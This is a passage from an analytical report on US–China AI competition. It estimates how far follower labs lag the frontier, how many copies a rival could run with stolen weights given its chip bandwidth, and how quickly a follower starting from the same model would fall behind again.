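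Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it, and that the other two methods add little. It calls this a weak guess and doesn't rule out that a big algorithmic breakthrough could change the conclusion.

Chinese labs act as if distillation matters. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts don't think this is the only explanation for their progress.

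We may soon know more about what happens when leading labs resist distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against it, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) links this to delays at DeepSeek and Z.ai. But the US government restricted Chinese labs' access to overseas data centres at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the defences caused.

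### How far behind are the followers now?

Several organisations have measured the lag. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index and checks how long ago the frontier was at a given model's level. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, does much the same with its own set of tests. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, reports DeepSeek's published estimate for its V4 model. For hacking skills, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes figures from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure. Many of the best open-weight models, meaning those whose developers publish the weights, are Chinese, so the comparisons overlap.

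| Source | Comparison | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | General | Since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | General | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CFR, citing DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | General | Spring 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
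| Clark, citing UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures fall between four and eight months. The two for DeepSeek V4 differ, partly because they come from different tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that new models arrive in jumps and rarely have exactly the same score. The measured lag therefore also depends on whether an analyst compares the follower with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line.

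The strongest recent challenge to the idea of a stable lag came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web interfaces. British and American government institutes then tested its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), where models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

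Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He thought it was "somewhat distilled" and probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. That is roughly what one would expect from a follower that trained its model partly on the leader's outputs.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, and Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, gave 2.7% in April. Gaps this small can still be consistent with a lag of six months, because test scores have a maximum and bunch together near it, as in the ten-step task above.

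A lag of four to eight months seems shorter than a tenfold compute gap should produce. In the figures Gundlach and colleagues use, the compute behind the largest models grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. Together, these make the frontier's *effective* compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grow 14-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute should be ten or eleven months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to a 2.4-fold gap in effective compute, and an eight-month lag to a nearly sixfold gap. So the followers seem to have made up part of a tenfold gap but not all of it, which is close to what Epoch AI guessed. The calculation is rough because the growth rates come from older models and nobody outside the labs knows the exact compute gap.

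It's less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its figures the lag has shrunk. But a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. Mowshowitz says the months are "denser now", because the frontier moves further in each one. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to eight points on its index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

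### What changes if the leader is superintelligent?

The lag in months is the number most likely to mislead. Suppose a superintelligent leader sped up AI research so much that effective compute at the frontier grew 14-fold every month instead of every year. If the follower received every discovery instantly and could use it at once, a tenfold compute gap would put the follower less than a month behind, but the difference in ability would be the same as before.

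Even with the same algorithms, the follower has to train a model before it can benefit from them, and having fewer chips makes training slower. A run that takes the follower three months takes a leader with ten times the compute about nine days. A three-month delay matters little when progress is slow, but if the frontier advances 14-fold a month, the follower's finished model will be thousands of times behind in effective compute. Epoch AI and CFR both suggest that AI systems that do research could therefore widen the gap in ability even if the gap in hardware stays the same.

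Today's followers also depend on things that a superintelligent leader could take away. The leading labs sell access to their models, publish some research and lose staff to competitors. A superintelligent leader could stop selling access, which would end distillation. Its AI could do the research, so few people would need to know how the new algorithms work. A single leak would then give a follower only the leader's current algorithms, which would quickly go out of date.

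The leaked algorithms might not suit a smaller lab, either. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones, and a leader would look for methods that work well on its own hardware. This pattern need not continue. A superintelligence might find a way to train very capable models with much less computing power, and existing trends are almost no help in estimating how likely that is.

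For these reasons, the follower would probably have the less capable model, but that model could still be strong by ordinary standards. In the example where the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, a tenfold efficiency gain let only the leader train a superintelligence. A hundredfold gain would have cut the compute needed from 1,000 units to 10, so the follower could have trained one too.

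## If the weights were copied, how many fast copies could a rival run?

A rival that steals the leader's weights can match the leader's capability without any training. But it may not have enough chips to run many copies, or good enough chips to run them quickly.

### How a chip runs a model

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from its memory and does about two calculations with every parameter. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for a model that fits on one chip:

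time per token = the larger of (size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × copies ÷ calculations per second)

A model with 70 billion parameters stored at eight bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. The calculations for one copy take 0.07 milliseconds, so a processor running one copy would be idle more than 99% of the time.

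Labs avoid this waste by *batching*. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token for many copies at once. In this example, it could serve about 300 copies before the calculations took as long as the reading. Each copy would still write about 47 tokens a second, as it would with the chip to itself.

In practice, the memory fills up first. Each copy needs its own *KV cache*, a working memory that stores what the model has worked out about the text so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. The weights in this example leave only 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes for caches, and each cache grows as its text gets longer. Caches also take time to read. To generate one token for each of 300 copies in a batch, the chip reads the weights once but has to read all 300 caches. With long texts, reading the caches can take longer than reading the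 weights.

This is why memory bandwidth usually matters more than calculating speed when a model writes. Calculating speed matters more when the model reads a prompt, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens at once. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in a version for each job. The version for reading prompts has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the version for writing has 4.

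A lab can speed up each copy by splitting the model over several chips, so that each chip reads only part of the weights. But the chips have to combine their results several times in each layer of the model, which takes longer with more chips. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, the 70-billion-parameter model generates about 47 tokens a second on one H100, 310 on 16 and only 210 on 64. With more realistic delays, Erdil finds a top speed of 189 tokens a second, on 24 chips. Even that speed relies on *speculative decoding*, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once.

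Once a follower has enough good, well-connected chips for one fast group, more chips let it run more groups. So even with fewer chips than the leader, it could run a few copies as fast as anyone's if its chips were excellent. With poor chips, it might never run a fast copy, however many it had.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, measured how much output a lab gives up for speed. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, using 160 to write text and 96 to read prompts. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each writing chip managed the following:

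| Copies per chip | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 20 | 1,943 |
| 24 | 41 | 974 |
| 8 | 67 | 538 |

Cutting the number of copies from 96 to 8 made each copy 3.3 times as fast, but the chip produced 72% less text. When the prompt and answer together were about half as long, the caches were smaller, so each chip could run 128 copies at slightly over 20 tokens a second.

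Whether a lab prefers many copies or fast ones depends on the work. Thousands of slow copies can search a large body of software for flaws, since each can take a different part. A single fast copy may sooner finish a long proof in which every step depends on the previous one.

Copies of a model this size are cheap to run. Erdil estimates that if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a copy of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, could generate 116 tokens a second for $1.10 per million tokens. Running one copy nonstop for a year would then cost about $4,000.

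### The AI 2027 forecast

The most detailed published estimate of how many copies a superintelligent leader could run is Dean's *Compute Forecast* of April 2025. It supports AI 2027, a scenario in which one American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its 2027 figures are all projections and depend on a chip Dean expects the leading company to design for inference. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes of memory, the compute of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s.

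Dean starts with 1,000 such chips and the ten-trillion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which takes up 5 terabytes at four bits per parameter. If each chip stores all the weights and leaves 1.8 terabytes free, it has 11 terabytes for caches. Dean allows about 25 gigabytes of cache per copy, for 20,000 tokens of text, so each chip can run 440 copies and the thousand chips can run 440,000. To generate one token for each of its copies, a chip has to read all 16 terabytes of weights and caches. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

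In the fast arrangement, each group of ten chips shares one set of weights and runs only ten copies, for a total of 1,000 copies. A group reads 5.3 terabytes per token at 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast as in the slow arrangement, but there are 440 times fewer copies, so together they write only about a fifteenth as much text.

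By the last quarter of 2027, Dean expects the leader to have 15 million H100e and to run AI researchers on 6% of it, rounded up to a million H100e, or 10,000 of the special chips. Dean also expects better algorithms to have shrunk the model to two trillion parameters, and forecasts 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The document's summary instead gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. That would be about twice as much text in total, and Dean doesn't explain the difference. The calculations below use the lower figures because they come from the detailed table.

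Two of the assumptions behind the 440,000 copies need checking, starting with the size of the caches. Dean allows about 25 gigabytes of cache per copy for a model with 250 layers and a width of 50,000 numbers. A standard design of that size would need about 250 gigabytes at four bits per number. But Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek's design shrinks the cache by up to 93%, which would bring it down to about 17 gigabytes. So Dean's allowance is reasonable for a model that compresses its cache.

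The other assumption is that the chips can do the calculations in time. Writing one token with each of 440 copies of a ten-trillion-parameter model takes 8.8 quadrillion calculations. Dean's chip would take at least 44 milliseconds to do them in 8-bit arithmetic, twice as long as it takes to read its memory, so each copy would write at most 23 tokens a second. Some recent chips are more than twice as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit, so the forecast could still narrowly hold with one of those. The late-2027 forecast doesn't have this problem, because each chip runs only about 60 copies of a much smaller model.

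### How the forecast compares with 2026

Dean's projections of total hardware have held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. For 2026, Dean expected the whole industry to make 25 million H100e, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will make 23 million. The leader's 15 million H100e also looks plausible. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and if its compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will pass 15 million in mid-2027.

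Nvidia's memory bandwidth has improved slightly faster than Dean expected. Rubin, its new chip for 2026, reaches 22 terabytes a second, compared with the 19.2 that Dean projected for its 2027 chip. But Epoch AI cites reports that large systems built from the next version, Rubin Ultra, have been delayed until 2028, and says Nvidia is cutting the memory of its 2027 flagship because memory is scarce and expensive.

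The special inference chip is the least well-supported part of the forecast. Dean assumes it has twice as much bandwidth per unit of compute as an H100, but bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than compute. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 2.5 times the compute of an H100 and only 2.2 times the bandwidth, using Dean's figure of 3.6 terabytes a second for an average H100. With a million H100e of Blackwell chips, the leader would have less than half the bandwidth Dean assumes, and could run about 270,000 copies instead of 600,000 at 430 tokens a second, if Blackwell chips can reach that speed at all.

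### What a smaller follower could run

Suppose a follower has copied the two-trillion-parameter model and has a tenth of the leader's hardware, or 1.5 million H100e. If it has the same kinds of chips as the leader and also uses 6% of them to run AI researchers, it can run 60,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Dean treats about ten words a second as the speed of human thought. By that rough standard, the follower's copies would match the output of 2.6 million people thinking around the clock.

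To match the leader's 600,000 copies, the follower would need the same million H100e that the leader uses, which is two thirds of its compute and would leave it 500,000. In Dean's forecast, the leader uses 35% of its compute for experiments, 22% to generate training data, 20% for training and 13% to serve customers. The follower's remaining 500,000 H100e would be just enough to keep its experiments at about a tenth of the leader's, with nothing left for customers, data or training. To keep its customers, who help pay for the chips, it would have to give up the experiments it needs to improve on the stolen model.

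The follower also needs chips with enough bandwidth. If the leader has the special inference chips and the follower has only Blackwell chips, the follower could run only about 400,000 copies at that speed, even using all 1.5 million H100e.

A follower with 600,000 copies would match only the number the leader chose to run. Dean keeps the share of compute the leader uses to run copies at 6% because by then the leader has plenty of AI researchers and is short of compute for their experiments. If more copies became useful, for example in a conflict, the leader could also use two thirds of its compute to run them and would have about six million.

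A single large Chinese site could run fewer copies, but still a lot. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus is running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, plus 8,000 older ones that matter little here. Each 910C can read 3.2 terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI, so together they have the bandwidth of about 93,000 H100s, slightly more than the site's total of 81,000 H100e. By Dean's figures, the site could run about 28,000 copies using all its chips, or about 1,700 using only 6% of them.

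| Hardware running copies | Compute (H100e) | Bandwidth, in H100s | Copies at 430 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, 6% of its chips | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Follower with a tenth of the hardware, 6% | 100,000 | 200,000 | 60,000 |
| The same follower, two thirds | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 600,000 |
| The same follower with only Blackwell chips, all of them | 1,500,000 | 1,330,000 | 400,000 |
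| Horinger, all of its chips | 81,000 | 93,000 | 28,000 |
| Horinger, 6% | 4,900 | 5,600 | 1,700 |

Converting by compute instead of bandwidth would have overstated Horinger's capacity, at almost 49,000 copies. Once the site expands, the same mistake could understate its capacity. Epoch AI expects two more buildings to open there by early 2028, and the second would hold about 76,000 of the Ascend 950 chips that Huawei designed for writing text. These chips have about half the compute of an H100 but slightly more bandwidth. The site's compute would grow by 74%, while its bandwidth would more than double, to that of about 205,000 H100s. It could then run about 61,000 copies, roughly as many as the tenth-sized follower runs on 6% of its hardware.

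### Do real chips serve models this well?

Measurements support converting by bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues compared their results for R1 with published ones for Nvidia chips, all at about 20 tokens a second per copy. Each Huawei chip generated 1,943 tokens a second in total, about 89% of an H100's 2,172. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, generated 1,850 in everyday service and 2,325 in a test. By Dean's unit, the Huawei chip has 89% of an H100's bandwidth and 76% of its compute. The exact match with bandwidth is partly luck, because the systems used different software and different numbers of copies.

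Many of the researchers on that paper work for Huawei, which has an interest in the result. A second paper about Huawei's own service, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports an even higher 2,400 tokens a second per chip, with each copy writing 20 tokens a second. Even if both figures were cut substantially, Huawei's chips would still seem much closer to an H100 at running models than their reputation for training suggests. But the H100 is an old chip, and Rubin has about seven times the bandwidth of a 910C.

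Dean's forecast looks optimistic beside these measurements. The 600,000 copies would generate a total of 258 million tokens a second. An H100 generates 2,172 tokens a second with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If a chip's output is inversely proportional to that parameter count, an H100 would generate about 40 tokens a second with a model that uses two trillion. Two million H100s' worth of bandwidth would then generate 80 million tokens a second, less than a third of Dean's figure. Even that total assumes each copy runs at only 18 tokens a second, a slow speed at which chips generate the most text overall.

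The comparison is a little unfair to Dean, because storing weights at four bits instead of eight could nearly double the output, and serving software has probably improved since 2025. Dean also adjusts parameter counts for models like R1, which use only part of their weights for each token, and R1's adjusted size is unclear. Still, the number of copies could easily be several times too high. That error would affect the leader and the follower about equally, so the follower would still have a tenth as many copies as the leader.

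Dean's speeds are harder to defend. Erdil estimates that on H100s a copy of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, can write at most 122 tokens a second, and a copy of DeepSeek-V3 at most 215. Epoch AI summarises Erdil's results as a rule of thumb that speed falls with the square root of a model's size and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Starting from the Llama figure, the rule gives a two-trillion-parameter model about 55 tokens a second on H100s and about 100 on chips with Rubin's bandwidth. Dean's figure for that model is 430. For the ten-trillion-parameter model, the rule gives about 45 on Rubin-like chips, compared with Dean's 1,350.

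Most of the disagreement is about how much communication between chips slows them down. Dean says the forecast doesn't fully account for this, and the figure of 1,350 assumes no such delays. A specialized inference chip might avoid many of these delays, since it would pack the equivalent of 60 H100-sized pieces of silicon into one unit. Cerebras, an American chipmaker, already sells a chip the size of a silicon wafer, with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes a second but only 44 gigabytes of memory.

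If fast copies do require special chips, then the kind of hardware a follower has could matter more than the amount. A leader with such chips could run copies at 430 tokens a second, while a follower with ordinary chips might be limited to 100 or less, however many it owned. The follower's copies would be just as capable, but they would need more than four hours to work through an argument that takes one of the leader's copies an hour. In a contest where each side has to respond to the other's moves, having slower copies could be worse than having fewer.

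Horinger would almost certainly have this problem. Running Dean's two-trillion-parameter model at 430 tokens a second would take at least 134 of Horinger's chips working together just to read the weights fast enough, and the chips would have about two milliseconds per token to do all their work and exchange results. Huawei is good at linking large numbers of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that Huawei's 384-chip system has 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. But the fastest copies Zuo and colleagues measured on Huawei's system wrote 67 tokens a second, and they were running a far smaller model.

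More realistically, Horinger would run many slow copies. If it used the same share of its chips for reading prompts as Zuo and colleagues did, and output again fell in proportion to the parameters used per token, it could run about 117,000 copies of the two-trillion-parameter model at 20 tokens a second. That is still about twice the speed of human thought by Dean's standard. The site could run about 6.3 million copies of R1 itself. These figures are for texts of about 4,000 tokens, and longer texts would reduce them.

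### When thinking takes most of the compute

So far, this section has assumed that every copy does the same amount of work per token written. But reasoning models can use far more tokens on a hard problem than on an easy one. If a superintelligence depends heavily on those extra tokens, the weights are only part of what makes it capable, and a rival that stole them would still need the computing power to generate the tokens.

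In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposes that a model needs 100 times as much compute per task to reach a given level of performance. The same chips can then do only 1% as many tasks at once. Ord notes that we could also think of this as the same number of copies working at 1% of the speed. On Dean's figures, the leader's 600,000 copies would do the work of 6,000, the tenth-sized follower's 60,000 the work of 600, and Horinger's 28,000 the work of 280. The ratios stay the same, but the smaller followers no longer have a large research workforce.

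Ord concludes that this would make stolen weights somewhat less valuable. Theft saves the cost of training, which is a small part of the total if running the model costs much more. If running it costs ten times as much as training it, for example, the thief still has to pay ten of every eleven dollars.

A follower with less hardware can run fewer copies of the same model, and it can also get worse answers to hard problems because it can't let the model think for as long. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), an earlier version of Ord's argument, gives the rule of thumb that ten times as much thinking helps about as much as five times as much training compute. By that rule, a leader with ten times the follower's hardware could use the same model to get answers as good as those of a model trained with five times the compute. This would only help with problems hard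 enough to use all of the follower's compute. The gains also tend to level off once thinking has increased a few hundred- or thousandfold, and they are largest in subjects like mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

However, the leader may put much of this thinking into the weights before anyone steals them. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, its program for playing the board game Go, in this way. An early version of the model chose moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, which was slow but gave better moves than the model's first guess. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the result of the search directly, and repeated the process with the improved model, so its first guesses got better with each round. If a leader trains its superintelligence like this, anyone who copies the weights gets the benefit of that thinking without having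 to redo it.

Dean's forecast is closer to this second picture. In late 2027 the leader spends 95% of its training compute on refining an existing model, which becomes five times smaller and far more capable. Even a follower with few chips would gain a lot by stealing those weights. Ord also allows that a thief could benefit even when running the model takes a lot of compute, if it needs only a few very good answers. It could use all its chips on one problem, such as how to make a chemical weapon, without ever running the model at scale.

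## Starting from the same model, would the lab with fewer chips fall behind again?

On the day a follower loads the leader's stolen weights, the two labs have equally capable models. Both then use copies of that model to build a better one, but the leader has more chips for this work. How quickly the gap in capability grows depends on how much AI research relies on compute once AIs are doing it.

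### Why AI researchers still need chips

An idea for a better way to train a model may seem excellent but fail in practice. To test it, a lab trains one model with the change and another without it, then compares them. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the lab may have to repeat the test at larger sizes before it risks a full training run. These tests use *experiment compute*. Cleverer researchers may waste less of it, but they still need some.

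Replacing human researchers with AIs ends the shortage of researchers but not the need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, running the AI researchers and training new models as separate uses of compute, any of which could limit progress. In Dean's forecast, the leader uses almost six times as much compute for experiments as for running its AI researchers. In an early sign of this shift, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who no longer waits for code, only for ideas and compute.

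### How fast would the follower move?

Gan's model of AI rivalry has a simple law for the pace of a lab's progress:

pace = research productivity × (research compute)^ε

A lab's research productivity depends on how capable its current model is, so two labs with the same model are equally productive and only compute separates them. Each lab's pace is then proportional to its research compute raised to the power ε, the research elasticity. With a tenth of the leader's research compute, the follower moves at 32% of the leader's pace if ε is 0.5, as Gan assumes, 10% if it is 1, and 56% if it is 0.25.

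Nobody has measured the elasticity well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an elasticity of about 0.22. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a tenth of the compute, progress would then slow to about 35% of its original pace.

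However, both figures are for a lab that loses chips but keeps its staff. AI researchers run on chips too, so a follower with a tenth of the hardware also has about a tenth of the researchers. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula add up to one, so a lab with a tenth of both inputs would progress at a tenth of the leader's pace.

Davidson and Houlden use a formula that is more favorable to the follower, because it accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. In their central case, a tenth as many researchers working in parallel contribute about a quarter as much, and progress depends equally on researchers and experiment compute. The follower's pace is then the square root of a quarter times the square root of a tenth, or about 16% of the leader's.

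The table shows the follower's lag after a year if the labs start level, both move at a steady speed and nothing more leaks.

| Research elasticity | Basis | Follower's pace, as a share of the leader's | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Researchers' guesses, cited by Davidson and Houlden | 60% | 4.8 months |
| 0.25 | Illustration | 56% | 5.3 months |
| 0.45 | Greenblatt's formula with equal staff, cited by Tadepalli | 35% | 7.7 months |
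| 0.5 | Assumption by Gan | 32% | 8.2 months |
| 0.8 | Central case of Davidson and Houlden, with AI researchers | 16% | 10.1 months |
| 1 | Greenblatt's formula with AI researchers | 10% | 10.8 months |

The higher elasticities seem more relevant to a superintelligence. A small lab today can hire excellent people even if it can't get chips, but that advantage shrinks as AIs take over the work. The change would probably be gradual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models each advance in AI as both increasing the research a given chip can do and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. As long as people still do some essential tasks, a follower with a good human team would be less handicapped than its chip count suggests.

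### How the gap reopens after one theft

The steady speeds in the table overstate how well the follower would keep up, because it moves at 32% of the leader's pace only while the two models are equally good. Once the leader has a better model, the follower is behind in both hardware and researchers.

In the scenario behind Gan's numbers, the leader starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and eighteen months later has one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Over that time, research productivity rises tenfold and compute doubles every six months. Suppose a follower steals the leader's model at the start, always has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns nothing more from the leader. By Gan's law, the follower has covered only about 15% of the distance when the leader finishes. At that point, it is ten months behind and the leader is progressing 23 times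 as fast. The follower finishes about 15 months after the leader.

This calculation uses an elasticity of 0.5, and a higher value would make the result worse for the follower. It also assumes that better models speed up research tenfold. With a smaller speedup, the result would be closer to the steady case.

The follower reaches the end in this example because Gan's scale stops at an AI that beats all human scientists. If abilities beyond that point matter, the leader will have spent those 15 months developing them.

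### Could AI improve very fast without new chips?

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI research gets faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains how this could happen. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates if AI improves faster than the work gets harder, and otherwise it slows down.

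Forethought illustrates this with AIs that write research papers. The numbers here are ten times those in its example, to make room for a smaller follower. The leader starts with ten AIs, each of which writes one paper a month. After 20 papers, their discoveries let the same chips run twice as many AIs, so the first doubling takes two months. If each further doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the 20 AIs write the next 30 papers in a month and a half, and each doubling is quicker than the last. In theory, the number of AIs becomes infinite after eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 months and so on, and progress slows down.

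If a follower has the same AI but a tenth of the leader's chips, it starts with one AI and takes ten times as long for every doubling. In the explosive case, the leader has doubled its AIs five times after about six months, while the follower is less than a third of the way to its first doubling. In the fizzling case, the follower also falls behind, but the software gap eventually settles at between five and six doublings, so the leader can run about 50 times as many AIs per chip.

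So a fizzle leaves the follower with a large but stable disadvantage, while an explosion makes the disadvantage grow until software approaches its limits. The leader would then have to slow down, and the follower could catch up if nobody stopped it. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient after AI takes over AI research, so the leader's software could improve enormously before reaching those limits.

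Which case applies depends on how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress accelerates. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 doublings for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Davidson and Houlden start from the same figure. They raise it because efficient training also produces more capable models. They then lower it because experiment compute would no longer be growing and software may become harder to improve. Their central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

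That is only weak evidence for an explosion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from better data, or from a few changes that help more at larger scales. If such changes are common, a lab that runs only small experiments might miss some of the best ideas.

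### How much do experiments limit the pace?

Even if AIs can do the work of millions of researchers, they may all end up waiting for the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection using a standard formula from economics:

pace = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here compute means experiment compute, labour means the work of human or AI researchers, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace of progress above 2^(−1/ρ) × compute. Estimates for American manufacturing put ρ at about −0.4. At that value, unlimited AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. At −0.2 the limit is 32-fold, and at zero there is no limit.

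Forethought doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The estimates come from situations where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also describe the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

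Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model takes half as much compute to train, a lab can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that the tests that matter are almost as big as the largest training runs, which grow as fast as the lab's resources allow. Forethought replies that the largest runs grew much faster than the chip supply for a decade, so the world could run far fewer such tests relative to its total compute, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reply, but total compute was also growing throughout that decade, so it doesn't show whether algorithms would keep improving if compute stood still.

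*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* has the only direct estimates for AI labs of how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, and they point in opposite directions. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, researchers and compute seemed to replace each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two hardly replaced each other at all, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. The data, especially on research compute and wages, are too limited to show which version is right.

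This dispute matters less for the follower's relative pace than one might expect. Cutting both compute and labour to a tenth in the formula above cuts the pace to a tenth, whatever the value of ρ. The speed limit is also proportional to compute. If ρ is −0.2, the leader can reach at most 32 times its present pace, and a follower with a tenth of the experiment compute can reach at most 3.2 times the leader's present pace. A better way to design experiments would help the leader as well as the follower.

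The dispute matters much more for how far ahead the leader gets before anyone can obtain more chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion compresses more than three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Their model sets ρ to zero, which means experiments impose no hard limit, and they describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Forethought tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

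Three years of ordinary progress means roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute. If the leader made that much progress in one year while a follower starting from the same model progressed at 32% of the leader's pace, the follower would end the year with a ninefold rise and be more than a hundredfold behind. At 10% of the leader's pace, it would have doubled its effective compute and be 500-fold behind. In both cases, the follower would be less than a year behind in calendar time.

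### One theft or continuing access?

So far, the follower has stolen one model and learned nothing since. Gan's model also lets knowledge keep leaking:

follower's pace = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

In Gan's scenario, the fraction δ is 10.6% a month, so the follower learns more from the leader the further it falls behind.

The next table uses the steady case again, where the follower's own research moves at 32% of the leader's pace. It compares a single theft, a theft followed by leakage at Gan's rate, and a spy who steals the latest weights every three months.

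| What the follower gets after the first theft | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 months | 16.4 months |
| Ideas, at Gan's rate of leakage | 4.6 months | 5.9 months |
| New weights every three months | 2.1 months at most | 2.1 months at most |

If ideas keep leaking, the lag never grows beyond about 6.4 months, because at that point the follower learns as much from the leader each month as it loses through slower research. If the follower regularly steals the leader's model, the lag returns to zero after each theft and then starts growing again. So a leader can rebuild its lead after a single theft, but not while a spy remains in place.

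Gan's own catch-up times, 12 months in the main scenario and 4.4 months when the follower has as much compute as the leader, are for a leader that stops. Comparing the two makes hardware look less important than it is, because only the follower in the main scenario gets leaks. The comparison also involves a hardware gap much bigger than tenfold, since the follower's own research in the main scenario is as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

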